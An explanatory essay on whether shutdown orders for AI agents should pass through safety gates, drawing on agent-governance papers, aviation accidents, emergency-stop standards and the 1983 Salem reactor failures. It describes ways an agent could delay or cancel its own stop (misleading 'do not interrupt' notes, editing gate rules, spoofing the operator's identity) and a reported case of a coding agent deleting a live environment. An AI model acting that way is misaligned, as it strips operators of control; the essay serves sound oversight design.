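# Should Shutdown Commands Pass Through the Same Safety Gates as Other Actions?

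## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and then carries it out with tools, for example by querying a database, sending email or paying out money. Its mistakes affect the outside world, so the people who deploy agents often put a safety gate between the agent and its tools. A safety gate checks a proposed action and allows, refuses or holds it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes permission gates among the controls for the stage at which an agent acts, and counts a channel for human approval and takeover among the core parts of an agent system.

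The question is whether a stop order should face the same checks as an agent's other actions. A stop order is an instruction from outside an agent or machine that it stop operating, which includes shutdown, deactivation and emergency stop. Stopping a system has consequences of its own, and people can order a stop by mistake or with bad intent, which is a reason to check the order. But a gate that checks stop orders may also block or delay an order that would have ended a harm already under way.

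### An agent that issues refunds

An online shop might use an agent to handle complaints, issue refunds and edit the customer database. Every refund or edit goes through a gate with four checks. The gate identifies who is making the request, compares the request with the shop's written policy, and estimates the risk of harm. It also holds large refunds, say $500 or more, until a human approves them.

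Much of this is ordinary commercial software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate for agents, and its *Policy Overview* gives the example of a rule that lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds only below $500. The gate runs outside the agent's code, so the check happens however the agent is designed. The gate refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example with nearly the same limit for a human user called John. This kind of gate can therefore take requests from people as well as programs, and the shop could send stop orders through it.

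Now suppose the agent misreads a change in the returns policy and starts refunding orders that customers never returned, issuing about one $450 refund a minute. The gate passes every refund because the request comes from the right agent, the amount is under the limit, and a single $450 refund looks harmless. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, attributes much of the danger of agents to such sequences, in which the rules permit each step but nobody authorized the result. An operator watching the accounts sees the pattern and orders the agent to stop.

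Which of the four checks should the shutdown order have to pass? The identity check is easy to justify, because without it anyone could close the shop's refund desk by halting the agent. The policy check is harder to justify. The shop wrote rules about refunds and edits, and if it has none about stopping, a gate that blocks whatever no rule permits will block the shutdown order. The risk check may well rate the order as hazardous, because the agent could be halfway through changing a customer's record. That rating might be correct, but it leaves out the risk of letting the agent continue. The operator is already a human, so requiring human approval would mean finding a second person, who may be unavailable. At $450 a minute, waiting twenty minutes for a signature costs $9,000.

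### Gates, interlocks and safe states

An admissibility check is the test a gate applies to decide whether an action is permitted, given its source and the current state of the system. For example, a cash machine checks that the PIN matches the card and that the balance covers the withdrawal before it pays out.

An interlock is a device or rule that prevents an operation until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not heat while its door is open, no matter who presses the button. Designers can also put interlocks on stopping, such as a rule that the refund agent may halt only after it finishes its current database edit.

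Such a rule would aim to put the agent in a safe state, one in which it can be left alone without causing harm. A car parked with the handbrake on is in a safe state, but a car whose engine has just been cut at motorway speed is not. For the refund agent, a safe state would have no payment half-sent and no record half-written. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the obligations take effect on 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, objects that the stop requirement leaves the hard questions unanswered,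 including who may stop the system and what counts as a safe state.

A system is fail-safe if, by design, a fault brings it to a safe state, usually by stopping it. On a typical fairground ride, electric power holds the brakes off, so a power cut applies them. Where stopping would be dangerous, the system has to be fail-operational, which means it keeps working after a fault. An airliner, for example, has to keep flying after it loses an engine. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with shutting down agents under test, similarly requires that if a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

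A fail-closed gate refuses everything when it breaks or its check is inconclusive, like a vault that stays locked in a power cut. A fail-open gate does the opposite, like a fire exit whose electric lock releases when the power goes. For refunds, fail-closed is the obvious choice because if the gate breaks, the money stays where it was and some customers wait. But if the same gate also handles stop orders, a breakdown blocks those too, and the agent keeps running with no way to halt it through that channel.

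### Why security engineers want every action checked

The main reason to treat a stop like any other action comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They picture a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door where a guard checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. If one door has no guard, an intruder will use it, and the guards at the other doors won't keep him out.

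Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle beyond normal operation, to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. This requires a system to keep checking access while it shuts down, when an intruder might hope the checks have stopped. It doesn't settle whether the order to begin a shutdown must itself be approved. A different part of the tutorial bears more directly on that question, because it counts unauthorized denial of use, such as crashing a system so that its rightful users cannot work, as one of three basic kinds of security violation. A forged stop order also denies those users the system, and an unguarded stop button would make that easy.

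Designers of agent gates have adopted the principle largely unchanged. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) borrows the classic criteria for a reference monitor, the traditional name for this type of guard: it must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Tallam extends complete mediation to every step of an agent's reasoning loop and makes the gate fail-closed, so an action proceeds only if every relevant enforcement layer positively confirms it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a gate for programming agents, works at a lower level, checking the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It intercepts each request before the operating system executes it, so a denied operation never happens.

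Some evidence suggests that safety gates are worth the effort. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small fixed rules that checked an agent's tool inputs and the state of the database. Besides making the agent safer, the rules raised the share of tasks that ended correctly, because they blocked writes that would have silently corrupted the data. Given this evidence, anyone who wants to exempt stop orders from such checks should explain why.

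Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may turn out to be fine. They also noticed a problem close to the present one, and offered no general answer to it. Suppose the owner of a file withdraws a user's access while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption.

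### Three events called "shutdown"

People disagree about gating shutdown partly because "shutdown" can refer to three different events. An operator may order the refund agent to stop. The agent may decide to stop on its own, because it has finished or because something looks wrong. Or the agent may shut down something else, such as a server, a pump or another program.

When an agent shuts down something else, it is taking an ordinary action with outside effects, and that action needs a gate as much as a refund does. A disputed incident at Amazon is an example. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing anonymous employees, blamed a 13-hour AWS outage the previous December on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Gizmodo's summary, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously, met a problem, and chose to delete and recreate the environment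 where it occurred. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineer working with it reportedly had broader permissions than usual. Amazon contested parts of the story. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, it acknowledged a single outage, in one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and attributed it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The two accounts differ on how much blame the agent deserves, but in both the permissions were too wide. Deleting a live environment is a kind of shutdown, and the episode gives no reason to exempt it from the gate.

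An agent's decision to quit is usually harmless when its work can wait, as the refund agent's can. It is more serious if someone depends on the agent, say to watch an alarm overnight, and the designer may then want the agent to hand over its work before it quits. Nobody outside the agent has ordered a stop in either case, so a check on quitting cannot prevent an operator from stopping a runaway agent.

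The dispute is about stop orders. In software, these can be hard to distinguish from an agent's own shutdown actions, because the command that ends the refund agent's process may be the same one an agent would use to end a database's process. A gate that checks only the command will treat the two alike, so it also has to check who issued the command and what it will end.

### Who gave the order, and whether it is wise

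"Checking" a stop order can also mean two things. An authority check establishes who gave the order and whether they are entitled to give it. A merits check assesses whether carrying out the order is a good idea in the circumstances. In the shop's gate, the identity check is an authority check and the risk estimate is a merits check. The policy check can include both, since a rule may specify who can issue refunds and cap the amount.

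Human approval is trickier because the approver is supposed to consider the merits, while the gate only confirms that an approval arrived. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, is explicit about this. Its monitor confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, without checking whether the reviewer judged correctly. *AgentBouncer* automates the judgment when its prepared rules do not cover a request, using a language model to assess whether the operation is necessary for the task and safe.

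Stop orders allow the same separation. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether agents comply with shutdown, inserts a stop order into a recorded run and gives the agent a way to verify a digital signature on it. Without the signature, the tester could not tell whether an agent that carried on was resisting shutdown or sensibly ignoring text that an attacker had planted. A valid signature establishes where the order came from, but not whether this is a good moment to stop.

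Perez makes a similar distinction in law between the authority to interrupt a system and the evidence that justifies interrupting it. The red button beside an escalator checks for neither, so anyone may press it and the escalator stops at once. But someone can also press it for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders. A stop that nothing required is a needless stop, which engineers call a spurious trip. The opposite error is a missed stop, one that was needed and ordered but happened too late or not at all. Checks tend to reduce needless stops but cause more missed ones. In the refund case, a needless stop means that some customers get their money an hour late, while a missed stop costs $450 a minute, so it would be odd to tolerate many missed stops to avoid a few needless ones. For the agent that watches an alarm, needless stops could easily be the worse error.

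A computer can verify a command's signature in a fraction of a second, but judging the command's merits may take minutes and may produce the wrong answer. If the agent does the judging, the system that needs correction decides whether to accept it. This is a central worry in research on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resistance or manipulation.

There are three possible positions. The first is that a stop order should pass through the same gate as every other action, because an exempt channel would be open to misuse. The second is that a stop order should pass through no gate, as with the emergency stop on an escalator or a factory machine, because a missed stop is generally worse than a needless one. The third is that a stop order should face a different, lighter check. The most natural choice is to check whether the sender has the authority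 to give the order, without judging whether the order is wise. This check is quick, and the agent cannot influence it.

Linux, the operating system on which much agent software runs, has long used a light check of this sort. Ordinary users can send a stop signal only to programs running under their own account, while an administrator can send one to any program. According to the manual pages of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, a program cannot catch, block or ignore the strongest signals, SIGKILL, which ends it, and SIGSTOP, which freezes it. A program that receives SIGKILL cannot finish what it was writing. A gentler signal, SIGTERM, allows a program to tidy up before it exits, but the program can ignore it.

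## How a safety gate can block or delay a stop

The shop's gate does much more than Linux's quick check of who sent a stop signal, and a stop order can get stuck at any of the extra steps. This can happen even if the gate is well built, because several of the failures below come from features that help it control refunds.

### When the gate is broken or out of reach

A fail-closed gate is a safe default for other actions, but it is unsafe for st orders because it can block them too. Suppose the server that holds the gate's rules crashes just before the operator orders the refund agent to stop. The gate refuses the order, so the agent keeps running and trying to pay out $450 a minute.

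Adding layers makes a stop order more likely to fail. In Tallam's design, an action proceeds only if every relevant layer confirms it. If a stop order needs four confirmations and each layer works 99.9% of the time, about one order in 250 will fail, assuming the layers fail independently. In practice, they probably fail together, and at the same times when someone needs to stop an agent.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a gate that a few companies are piloting. The gate fails closed, meaning it blocks actions when it isn't working, so an outage in the gate becomes an outage in every agent behind it. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this but still think failing closed is right, because a gate that fails open gives guarantees only when nothing is wrong.

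A broken gate that refuses everything also refuses a runaway agent's refunds, but this prevents further damage only if every harmful action has to pass through the gate. Payments that the gate approved earlier may still be on their way to the bank, and the agent may have a tool that someone connected without going through the gate.

Partial breakdowns are more worrying because they can block the stop order alone. A fail-closed gate also refuses a request when a check is inconclusive. The agent uses its credential every minute, so the gate may have a recent confirmation stored. If the operator last logged in a week ago and the service that confirms her identity is down, the gate can keep approving the agent's refunds while refusing her order to stop them.

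Oswal and Cadeddu's own gate avoids part of this problem. It checks a kill switch each time an agent requests permission, so once someone has set the switch, the agent's next action fails. An outage in the gate also blocks the agent's actions. But someone still has to be able to reach the switch, and setting it doesn't stop an action already under way.

A gate can also fail because it shares something with the agent. If both run on the same server, an agent stuck in a loop can use up the memory and severely slow the gate. A network fault may cut the operator's office off from the cloud while the agent, which runs close to the payment system, keeps working. Or the shop may have issued the same credential to the agent and the operator's stop tool. When it expires at midnight, the agent's open payment session stays valid until morning, but the operator can't start a new session to stop it.

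For this reason, Oswal and Cadeddu regard checks inside the agent's own process as the weakest kind, although these checks are also the most common. A stop order is unnecessary if the agent crashes along with the gate, so the shop should look for faults that disable the gate but leave the agent running.

### Queues and wrong readings

If the gate handles requests in the order they arrive, a stop command waits behind the requests already in the queue. If those include refunds, the gate will approve them before it processes the command meant to prevent them.

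The wait is short when the gate isn't busy, but people don't usually stop agents at those times. An agent that is refused tends to try again, whereas a person would read the error message and give up. Oswal and Cadeddu note that agents retry most persistently when they attempt something the gate can't handle. They designed their log of unknown actions to keep one row per type of action, because an agent in a loop could fill a log that recorded every attempt. The same loop could fill the gate's queue and delay a stop command.

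They also describe a bottleneck in record-keeping. If a gate signs each decision into a chain of records before it answers, every request has to wait for the previous signature. This delays typical responses somewhat and the slowest ones much more, so a gate's average response time is a poor guide to how long a stop order will wait in an emergency.

Interlocks can also delay a stop, because they depend on a reading of the system's state. Suppose the refund agent may halt only after it finishes its current database edit. The gate might rely on a flag that the agent sets when it starts an edit and clears when it finishes. If the database connection drops halfway, nothing clears the flag, and the gate holds the stop order for an edit that ended long ago. A stale reading can also make a stop look unnecessary. If the agent is running again after last night's maintenance but its status is still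 "stopped", the gate may discard the order as a duplicate.

Such errors can last. One of Oswal and Cadeddu's own components was supposed to verify records, but for fifty days it verified nothing while reporting that it was ready. It reported this whenever it detected no problems, and a disconnected component detects none.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a gate for AI agents that control robots and tested it in simulation. The gate includes a monitor that watches each action while it runs and can interrupt it. The monitor missed 38.7% of rule violations overall. It did worst when a person came too close to the robot, catching only 24.8% of those cases. By design, it was sensitive enough to react to people only when the settings described the workspace as shared with humans. If the settings are out of date, the robot will carry on working beside someone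 who has just walked in.

### Risk scores, and an agent that can affect them

A $450 refund scores as low-risk because it is small, routine and fairly easy to reverse. A stop order scores as high-risk on the same scale because it affects every waiting customer and may leave a record half-written. A gate that holds high-impact or irreversible actions for approval will therefore hold the stop order.

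In Qin and colleagues' system, each robot action has a declared risk level and a note on whether it can be undone. When they tested the approval step in a workspace shared with people, it blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the step every such request went through. This is useful when a robot is about to lift something heavy, but the same step would block an unapproved shutdown if a shop had listed "terminate agent" as a high-risk action. Their system also has a separate interface that lets a human interrupt the robot at any time, if the settings allow it. The approvals in the test were random computer signals, so the test didn't measure how long real people take to answer.

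The scoring goes wrong because it compares each action with doing nothing, which leaves out the risk of letting the agent continue. To estimate that risk, the gate would need to know what the agent is doing wrong, and often the operator has only just found that out.

The agent can also influence the gate, even without bad intent. In the example above, the agent sets the flag that marks an edit as in progress. If it is stuck in a loop and starts a new edit as soon as it finishes the last one, the flag may never clear long enough for the gate to let the stop through. If a language model does the risk check, it may read the agent's notes, and a note such as "final stage of 40 refunds, do not interrupt" could be enough to delay the stop. The agent may even be able to edit the gate's rules if they are stored in the customer database it works on.

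The way a gate identifies callers is another weak point. Oswal and Cadeddu warn about systems in which the gate relies on the agent's own software to identify the caller, since the agent can then choose its own identity. In the shop, such an agent could cancel the operator's stop order by sending a message under her identity. Their gate takes the identity from the connection, using facts about the running program that the program can't choose.

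### A time budget for one stop order

Even if nothing breaks, the delays add up. The table shows one stop order passing through the shop's gate, using invented but plausible figures. The queue is long because the gate also serves the shop's other agents. Meanwhile, the refund agent keeps paying out one $450 refund a minute.

| Stage | Delay | Refunds paid meanwhile | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and policy checks | under 1 second | 0 | $0 |
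| Queue of 90 requests at 2 seconds each | 3 minutes | 3 | $1,350 |
| Risk check by a language model, with one timeout and retry | 1 minute | 1 | $450 |
| Finding a colleague to approve the stop | 20 minutes | 20 | $9,000 |
| Total | about 24 minutes | 24 | $10,800 |

The shop could also use the loss it is willing to accept to calculate how quickly a stop order must take effect. If it will accept losing $1,800 after the operator gives the order, the order must take effect within four minutes. The queue and the risk check take all four minutes, leaving no time for approval. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and all of them make the same mistake, it loses $4,500 a minute and the limit falls to 24 seconds. The queue alone takes more than seven times that long.

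Checks that a computer can do by fixed rules cause almost none of the delay. In simulation, Qin and colleagues' gate took an average of 0.47 microseconds, about half a millionth of a second, to decide whether a robot could act. On a real robot, they expect each message between programs to add between 100 and 500 microseconds, which is still negligible compared with a three-minute queue. The shop would save a great deal of money by not making the order to stop wait for other requests, a slow model or a colleague who is at lunch, but it would save none by dropping the identity check.

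The table starts when the operator gives the order, so it leaves out the time she needed to notice the problem. If she watched for ten minutes to be sure, another $4,500 was already gone. An operator who knows that a stop takes 24 minutes has a reason to order one earlier, on weaker evidence, and some of those stops will be needless. A slow gate could therefore increase the number of needless stops, which it was meant to reduce. It might also have the opposite effect, since Oswal and Cadeddu expect operators to hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

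### Warsaw and Lauda Air

Aircraft designers have also faced this problem. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. Airliners slow down on the runway using wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which redirect engine air forwards) and spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift). Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software let them deploy only when its sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

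*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the exact conditions. The reversers would open only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers would rise under the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed.

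Other crews had warned of sudden changes in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked the aircraft against the crosswind, and the right main wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes immediately, and about four seconds after touchdown the crew set the levers to full reverse thrust, but neither worked. The software released the spoilers and reversers only when the left landing gear registered contact, nine seconds after the right and 1,525 metres along the runway. The wheel brakes began working about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died.

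The sensors were working. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, leaving too little weight on the wheels to compress both shock absorbers. The wheels could not meet the speed condition either, because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water instead of turning. The spoilers would have pushed the aircraft down onto its wheels, but the software would not release them until there was enough weight on the wheels. An interlock on the refund agent could create a similar circular dependency. If the agent may halt only when it has no edits open, and it keeps opening new ones, the condition for halting it cannot be met until it has halted.

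Leyman estimated that the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop. If the software had accepted contact from one main gear and the nose wheel, as it did on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have needed 2,745 metres and stopped just short of the end of the runway. But with the software unchanged, a landing within the speed and tailwind limits of Lufthansa's manual would have needed only 2,225 metres. Leyman saw no point in singling out one cause. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw mainly blamed the crew's decisions and said that the design had limited their use of the brakes. It also found that the crew had no way to override the interlock in an emergency, and it recommended that Airbus look into providing an override.

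An override could have given the crew at Warsaw the reversers a few seconds sooner, when they needed them, but it could also allow a reverser to open in flight, which can destroy an aircraft within seconds. On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, was climbing away from Bangkok when the reverser on its left engine opened at about 24,700 feet. The cockpit recording ended 29 seconds later as the aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died. The *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), from Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee, describes simulations indicating that the pilots could have kept control only by applying full wheel and full rudder within four to six seconds.

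The 767 had an interlock too. Hydraulic pressure had to pass through two valves before a reverser could open. The first valve normally stayed shut in flight, and a spring held the second in the position that keeps the reverser closed. But Boeing had also added a safety feature that detected a reverser drifting open and pushed it shut. To do this, it opened the first valve, even in flight. If another fault moved the second valve while the first was open, the pressure could open the reverser instead of closing it.

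Investigators never established which fault occurred because the wreckage was too badly damaged. According to *Boeing 767-300ER*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a single wiring fault could have activated both valves because their wires ran through the same bundles. Boeing later separated the system that opens the reverser from the one that closes it and then added a third lock.

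The Lauda Air accident shows the risk of letting stop orders skip the gate. The feature that pushed reversers shut was exempt from the ground check, presumably because closing a reverser in flight looks harmless. The exemption became dangerous because the closing system shared parts with the opening system. A channel that bypasses the shop's gate should therefore only be able to stop the agent. If an operator can also use it to restart the agent or raise its refund limit, those actions will skip the checks too.

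The accident also showed how badly experts can misjudge the harm from an action taken at the wrong time. Before 1991, airlines had reported more than 100 cases of reversers opening in flight, and none on a large airliner had caused a control problem. The industry had tested the danger mainly at low speed and low power, and newer aircraft like the 767 had their engines closer to the wing. Someone who estimates the harm from a needless stop using past incidents could make the same mistake. The estimate is easier for the refund agent, because customers can wait an hour for their money.

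### A button that needs a three-second press

Cars with a start button have a simpler interlock on stopping. A manufacturer can require a longer press to shut the engine down, so that an accidental press doesn't cut it out on a motorway. In 2009 a driver in a loaned Lexus ES 350 crashed near San Diego after he couldn't stop the car. TechYes' *Regulators keyless ignition safety standards proposal* (2011) reports that he didn't know he had to press the button for three seconds to shut the engine down.

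That is a news item's account of what a driver knew, so it is weak evidence about the cause of the crash. The weakness in the design is clearer, because a frightened person is likely to jab at the button several times, and a button that needs a three-second press won't respond to any of them. Even a correct press takes three seconds, during which the car travels about 90 metres at 110 km/h. The bigger danger is that the driver concludes the button doesn't work and stops trying.

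NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, proposed a common standard for keyless ignition controls in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), citing drivers' inability to stop a moving vehicle in a panic. The proposal followed complaints about crashes in which cars had accelerated unintentionally, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA addresses keyless ignition systems*. SEMA News (2011) reported that drivers would have had to press the button for half a second and that the engine would have had to respond within a second of the initial push. Automotive Fleet (2011) noted that the half-second press would have applied whether or not the car was moving. The proposal therefore kept a check against accidental presses but made it short enough that a driver might pass it without noticing.

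There was also pressure for a stricter interlock, because a driver who turns off the engine without putting the car in park may get out and leave it free to roll away. *Keyless Ignition Comments* (2012), by the vehicle safety research firm Safety Research & Strategies, argued that preventing this was the main purpose of the existing standard. It cited Chrysler's 2008 recall of the Dodge Challenger, whose drivers could switch off the engine in another gear and walk away with the key fob. The agency had already argued that if the button did not work outside park, some drivers might walk away with the engine running, which could add to the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning. The firm replied that this argument made no sense.

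The agency proposed letting the engine stop and sounding a warning if the car was not in park. The shop's gate could similarly carry out the stop at once and warn the operator that a database record might be half-written, so that someone could repair it afterwards.

### Fail-closed gates for robots

A robot can hurt people, and a one-second delay at its software gate may matter. Qin and colleagues send every command to the robot through a single channel so that nothing can bypass the gate, and they found no bypasses in their logs. But if the gate crashes, that channel is blocked, and the designer has to choose between letting the robot act unsupervised and halting all its actions. Qin and colleagues chose to halt, and they concede that this cautious default may itself cause failures in time-critical operations.

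For a robot standing still on a flat floor, halting all actions has the same effect as a stop. But a robot holding a heavy load over someone, or with a sleeve caught in its gripper, has to move again before it is safe, and a fail-closed gate that has crashed will block that movement too. The A320 at Warsaw had a similar problem because it could not stop on the runway until its spoilers deployed.

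Qin and colleagues suggest backup components, mathematical checks of the gate's rules and a separate watchdog to monitor the gate, but leave all three to future work. They also accept that some reactions are too urgent for any gate of this kind. They would rely on the robot's low-level controller or on hardware interlocks to avoid a collision at the last moment, or for motor control that works in less than a millisecond.

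## What industrial standards require of an emergency stop

Factories have long needed hardware that can stop a machine without going through its software. The main international standard for this hardware is the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850. It applies to almost any machine, whatever its power source. The 2015 edition replaced one from 2006, and ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

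Under this standard, a person can stop a machine without passing any check, which is close to the position that stop orders should go through no gate. But designers must do a good deal of checking before anyone presses the button, and the machine's users must do more before they restart it.

### One action to stop, several to restart

ISO requires that a single human action, usually hitting a red button or pulling a cord, be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, so a machine must stop in maintenance mode just as it would in production. However, the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people or put out fires. If a press has closed on someone's arm, a stop that disabled the control for opening the press would leave that person stuck.

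The stop then stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, typically by twisting or pulling the button back out. Until then, no start command may affect the stopped operations. The reset must not start the machine itself, but only allow someone to start it with a separate command.

*Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO's standard, requires every emergency stop button that has been pressed on a large machine to be reset before the machine can run. This prevents a worker who thinks the problem is over from restarting the machine by resetting only the nearest button. If a long pull cord is not fully visible from the reset point, the instructions should tell people to inspect its whole length before resetting it.

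Stopping is therefore almost unchecked, while restarting takes at least two deliberate actions. This asymmetry makes sense because a needless stop usually just reduces production, while a needless restart can kill a mechanic whose hands are inside the machine. The person at the controls may not be able to see the mechanic.

The shop could treat its refund agent the same way. The operator would stop the agent with one action, which the agent could not undo. Clearing the stop would not resume the refunds. Resuming them would take a separate start command, which could go through the gate like any other action, since a delay there would do little harm.

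The standard does guard against accidental presses, for example with a raised collar around the button. In 1996 ISO added that such measures should not make the button harder to reach. A collar can prevent accidental contact without delaying a deliberate press, unlike the three-second press required on the Lexus.

The ISO rule that applies most directly to gates requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The person pressing it therefore doesn't have to judge the merits of stopping at that moment. The standard's general requirements contain no authority check either, and the 1996 edition asked for buttons that were easy to use for the operator "and others who may need to operate" them. This works in a factory because only people inside the building can reach the button. A stop order for a software agent may arrive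 over a network from anywhere, so the lack of an authority check is harder to copy.

### Which kinds of stop count

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), divides stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The moving parts lose power at once | Yes |
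| 1 | The machine slows down under control, then the moving parts lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine slows down under control and keeps its power | No |

A category 0 stop is the simplest, but it isn't always the fastest. A heavy saw blade may coast for a long time after it loses power, while a motor that still has power can brake it. ISO requires designers to choose between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks of the particular machine.

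Both of these categories end with the moving parts unpowered, which the 1996 edition required of any emergency stop. After a category 2 stop, the machine is stationary but still powered, so a software fault could start it moving while someone is reaching into it. Category 2 is useful for ordinary pauses, such as when a robot arm holds its position between jobs.

The stop categories have rough equivalents for the refund agent. Immediately ending its process and cancelling its payment credentials would resemble category 0. For category 1, the shop could give the agent five seconds to finish its database edit, then cancel the credentials whether or not it had finished. The interlock described earlier had no such deadline, so it could hold the stop indefinitely. Asking the agent to pause while it keeps its credentials would resemble category 2, and would work only if the agent stayed paused.

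### From the button to the motor

Suppose a worker on a conveyor line sees the belt catch a colleague's sleeve, and hits the emergency stop. In a typical design, four things happen.

1. The button forces two pairs of electrical contacts apart and latches in place. A rigid link moves the contacts, so opening them does not depend on a spring.
2. Each pair had been letting current flow to one of two switches inside a device called a safety relay. Both currents stop, and both switches open.
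3. Either switch is enough to break the circuit that carries a "safe torque off" signal to the motor's drive, the electronics that feed the motor.
4. With the circuit broken, the drive can no longer supply the energy that turns the motor, and the belt coasts to a halt.

This is a category 0 stop. For category 1, the drive would first brake the motor, and a timer in the safety relay would remove the torque after a set delay.

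The conveyor's ordinary control program has no part in these steps, so the stop works even if that program has crashed or caused the problem. No component checks whether the worker was right to press the button.

The safety relay checks that both switches have opened, but only before a restart. Electrical contacts can weld together after long use. If one switch has welded shut, the other still stops the belt. A monitoring circuit then detects that the first one never opened, and the relay will not switch back on.

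### Shutting down a process plant

Refineries and chemical plants use a different standard, IEC 61511, for the automatic systems that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. The standard calls for enough separation between the safety system and the ordinary control system that a fault in the control system can't disable the safety system. This matters because the shutdown may be needed when the control system has already failed. A plant that ran both systems on one computer would have the same weakness as a company that runs its agent and its safety gate on one server.

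These safety systems are usually "de-energize-to-trip", where "trip" means an emergency shutdown. Like the fairground ride's brakes, they are fail-safe. For example, an electric current holds a fuel valve open against a spring, and the system closes the valve by cutting the current. A broken cable also cuts the current and so closes the valve, whereas a failure in the shop's gate blocks the stop.

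De-energize-to-trip causes more needless stops, since a loose wire can shut down the plant. Engineers can reduce them by using several sensors and stopping the plant only when enough of them signal a fault. Where losing power would not bring the equipment to a safe state, as with a firewater pump, engineers need to monitor the wiring and provide backup power.

IEC 61511 also calls for a manual means of shutdown, such as a button, that acts on the valves or breakers without passing through the safety system's logic, unless the plant's safety specification provides for an exception. Some plants have to shut down in a set order. Perez treats this as a different kind of stop from the escalator's, but one press can start a sequence too.

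### The Salem reactor, February 1983

Nuclear plants follow their own standards, but two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey show how useful a separate manual route can be. The power that held the reactor's control rods out of the core ran through two circuit breakers. If either one opened, the rods would drop and shut the reactor down.

Each breaker could open in two ways. An "undervoltage" attachment opened it when a current stopped, and a "shunt" coil opened it when a current started. The automatic safety system used only the undervoltage attachment, while the operators' manual switch used both, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

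At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the automatic system signaled a trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later, as the NRC (1983) explained in answers to a US senator.

The undervoltage attachments had lost their current as intended, but their latches had stuck. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) lists dirt, wear and a lack of lubrication among the possible causes. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until the month before. A de-energize-to-trip design protects against a cut cable, but it doesn't help if the mechanism at the end of the cable is jammed. The manual trip worked because it also energized the shunt coils.

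The same failure had occurred three days earlier without anyone noticing. On 22 February an operator tripped the reactor 3.6 seconds after the automatic order, and the staff assumed the automatic system had shut it down. They restarted the reactor the next day. A computer printout showed the true sequence, but no procedure explicitly required anyone to examine the timing. The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000.

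Neither event caused harm, partly because the reactor was at low power. If it had been at full power and had lost all the water that carries heat away, the operators would have had a little over a minute to trip the reactor without damaging it. After about a minute and a half, a trip would have done little to limit the peak pressure. A later analysis, NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, estimated the probability of core damage from the two events combined at 0.46%.

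In both events, Dircks reported, the operators took 20 to 30 seconds to evaluate the state of the plant before tripping the reactor, which was in effect a merits check. On 25 February a control room display already showed that the automatic system had demanded a trip, but the operators neither understood nor trusted the display. Later tests partly supported their doubts by showing that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could set off the alarm without fully activating the trip system. The NRC considered their response time reasonable, given their training and procedures.

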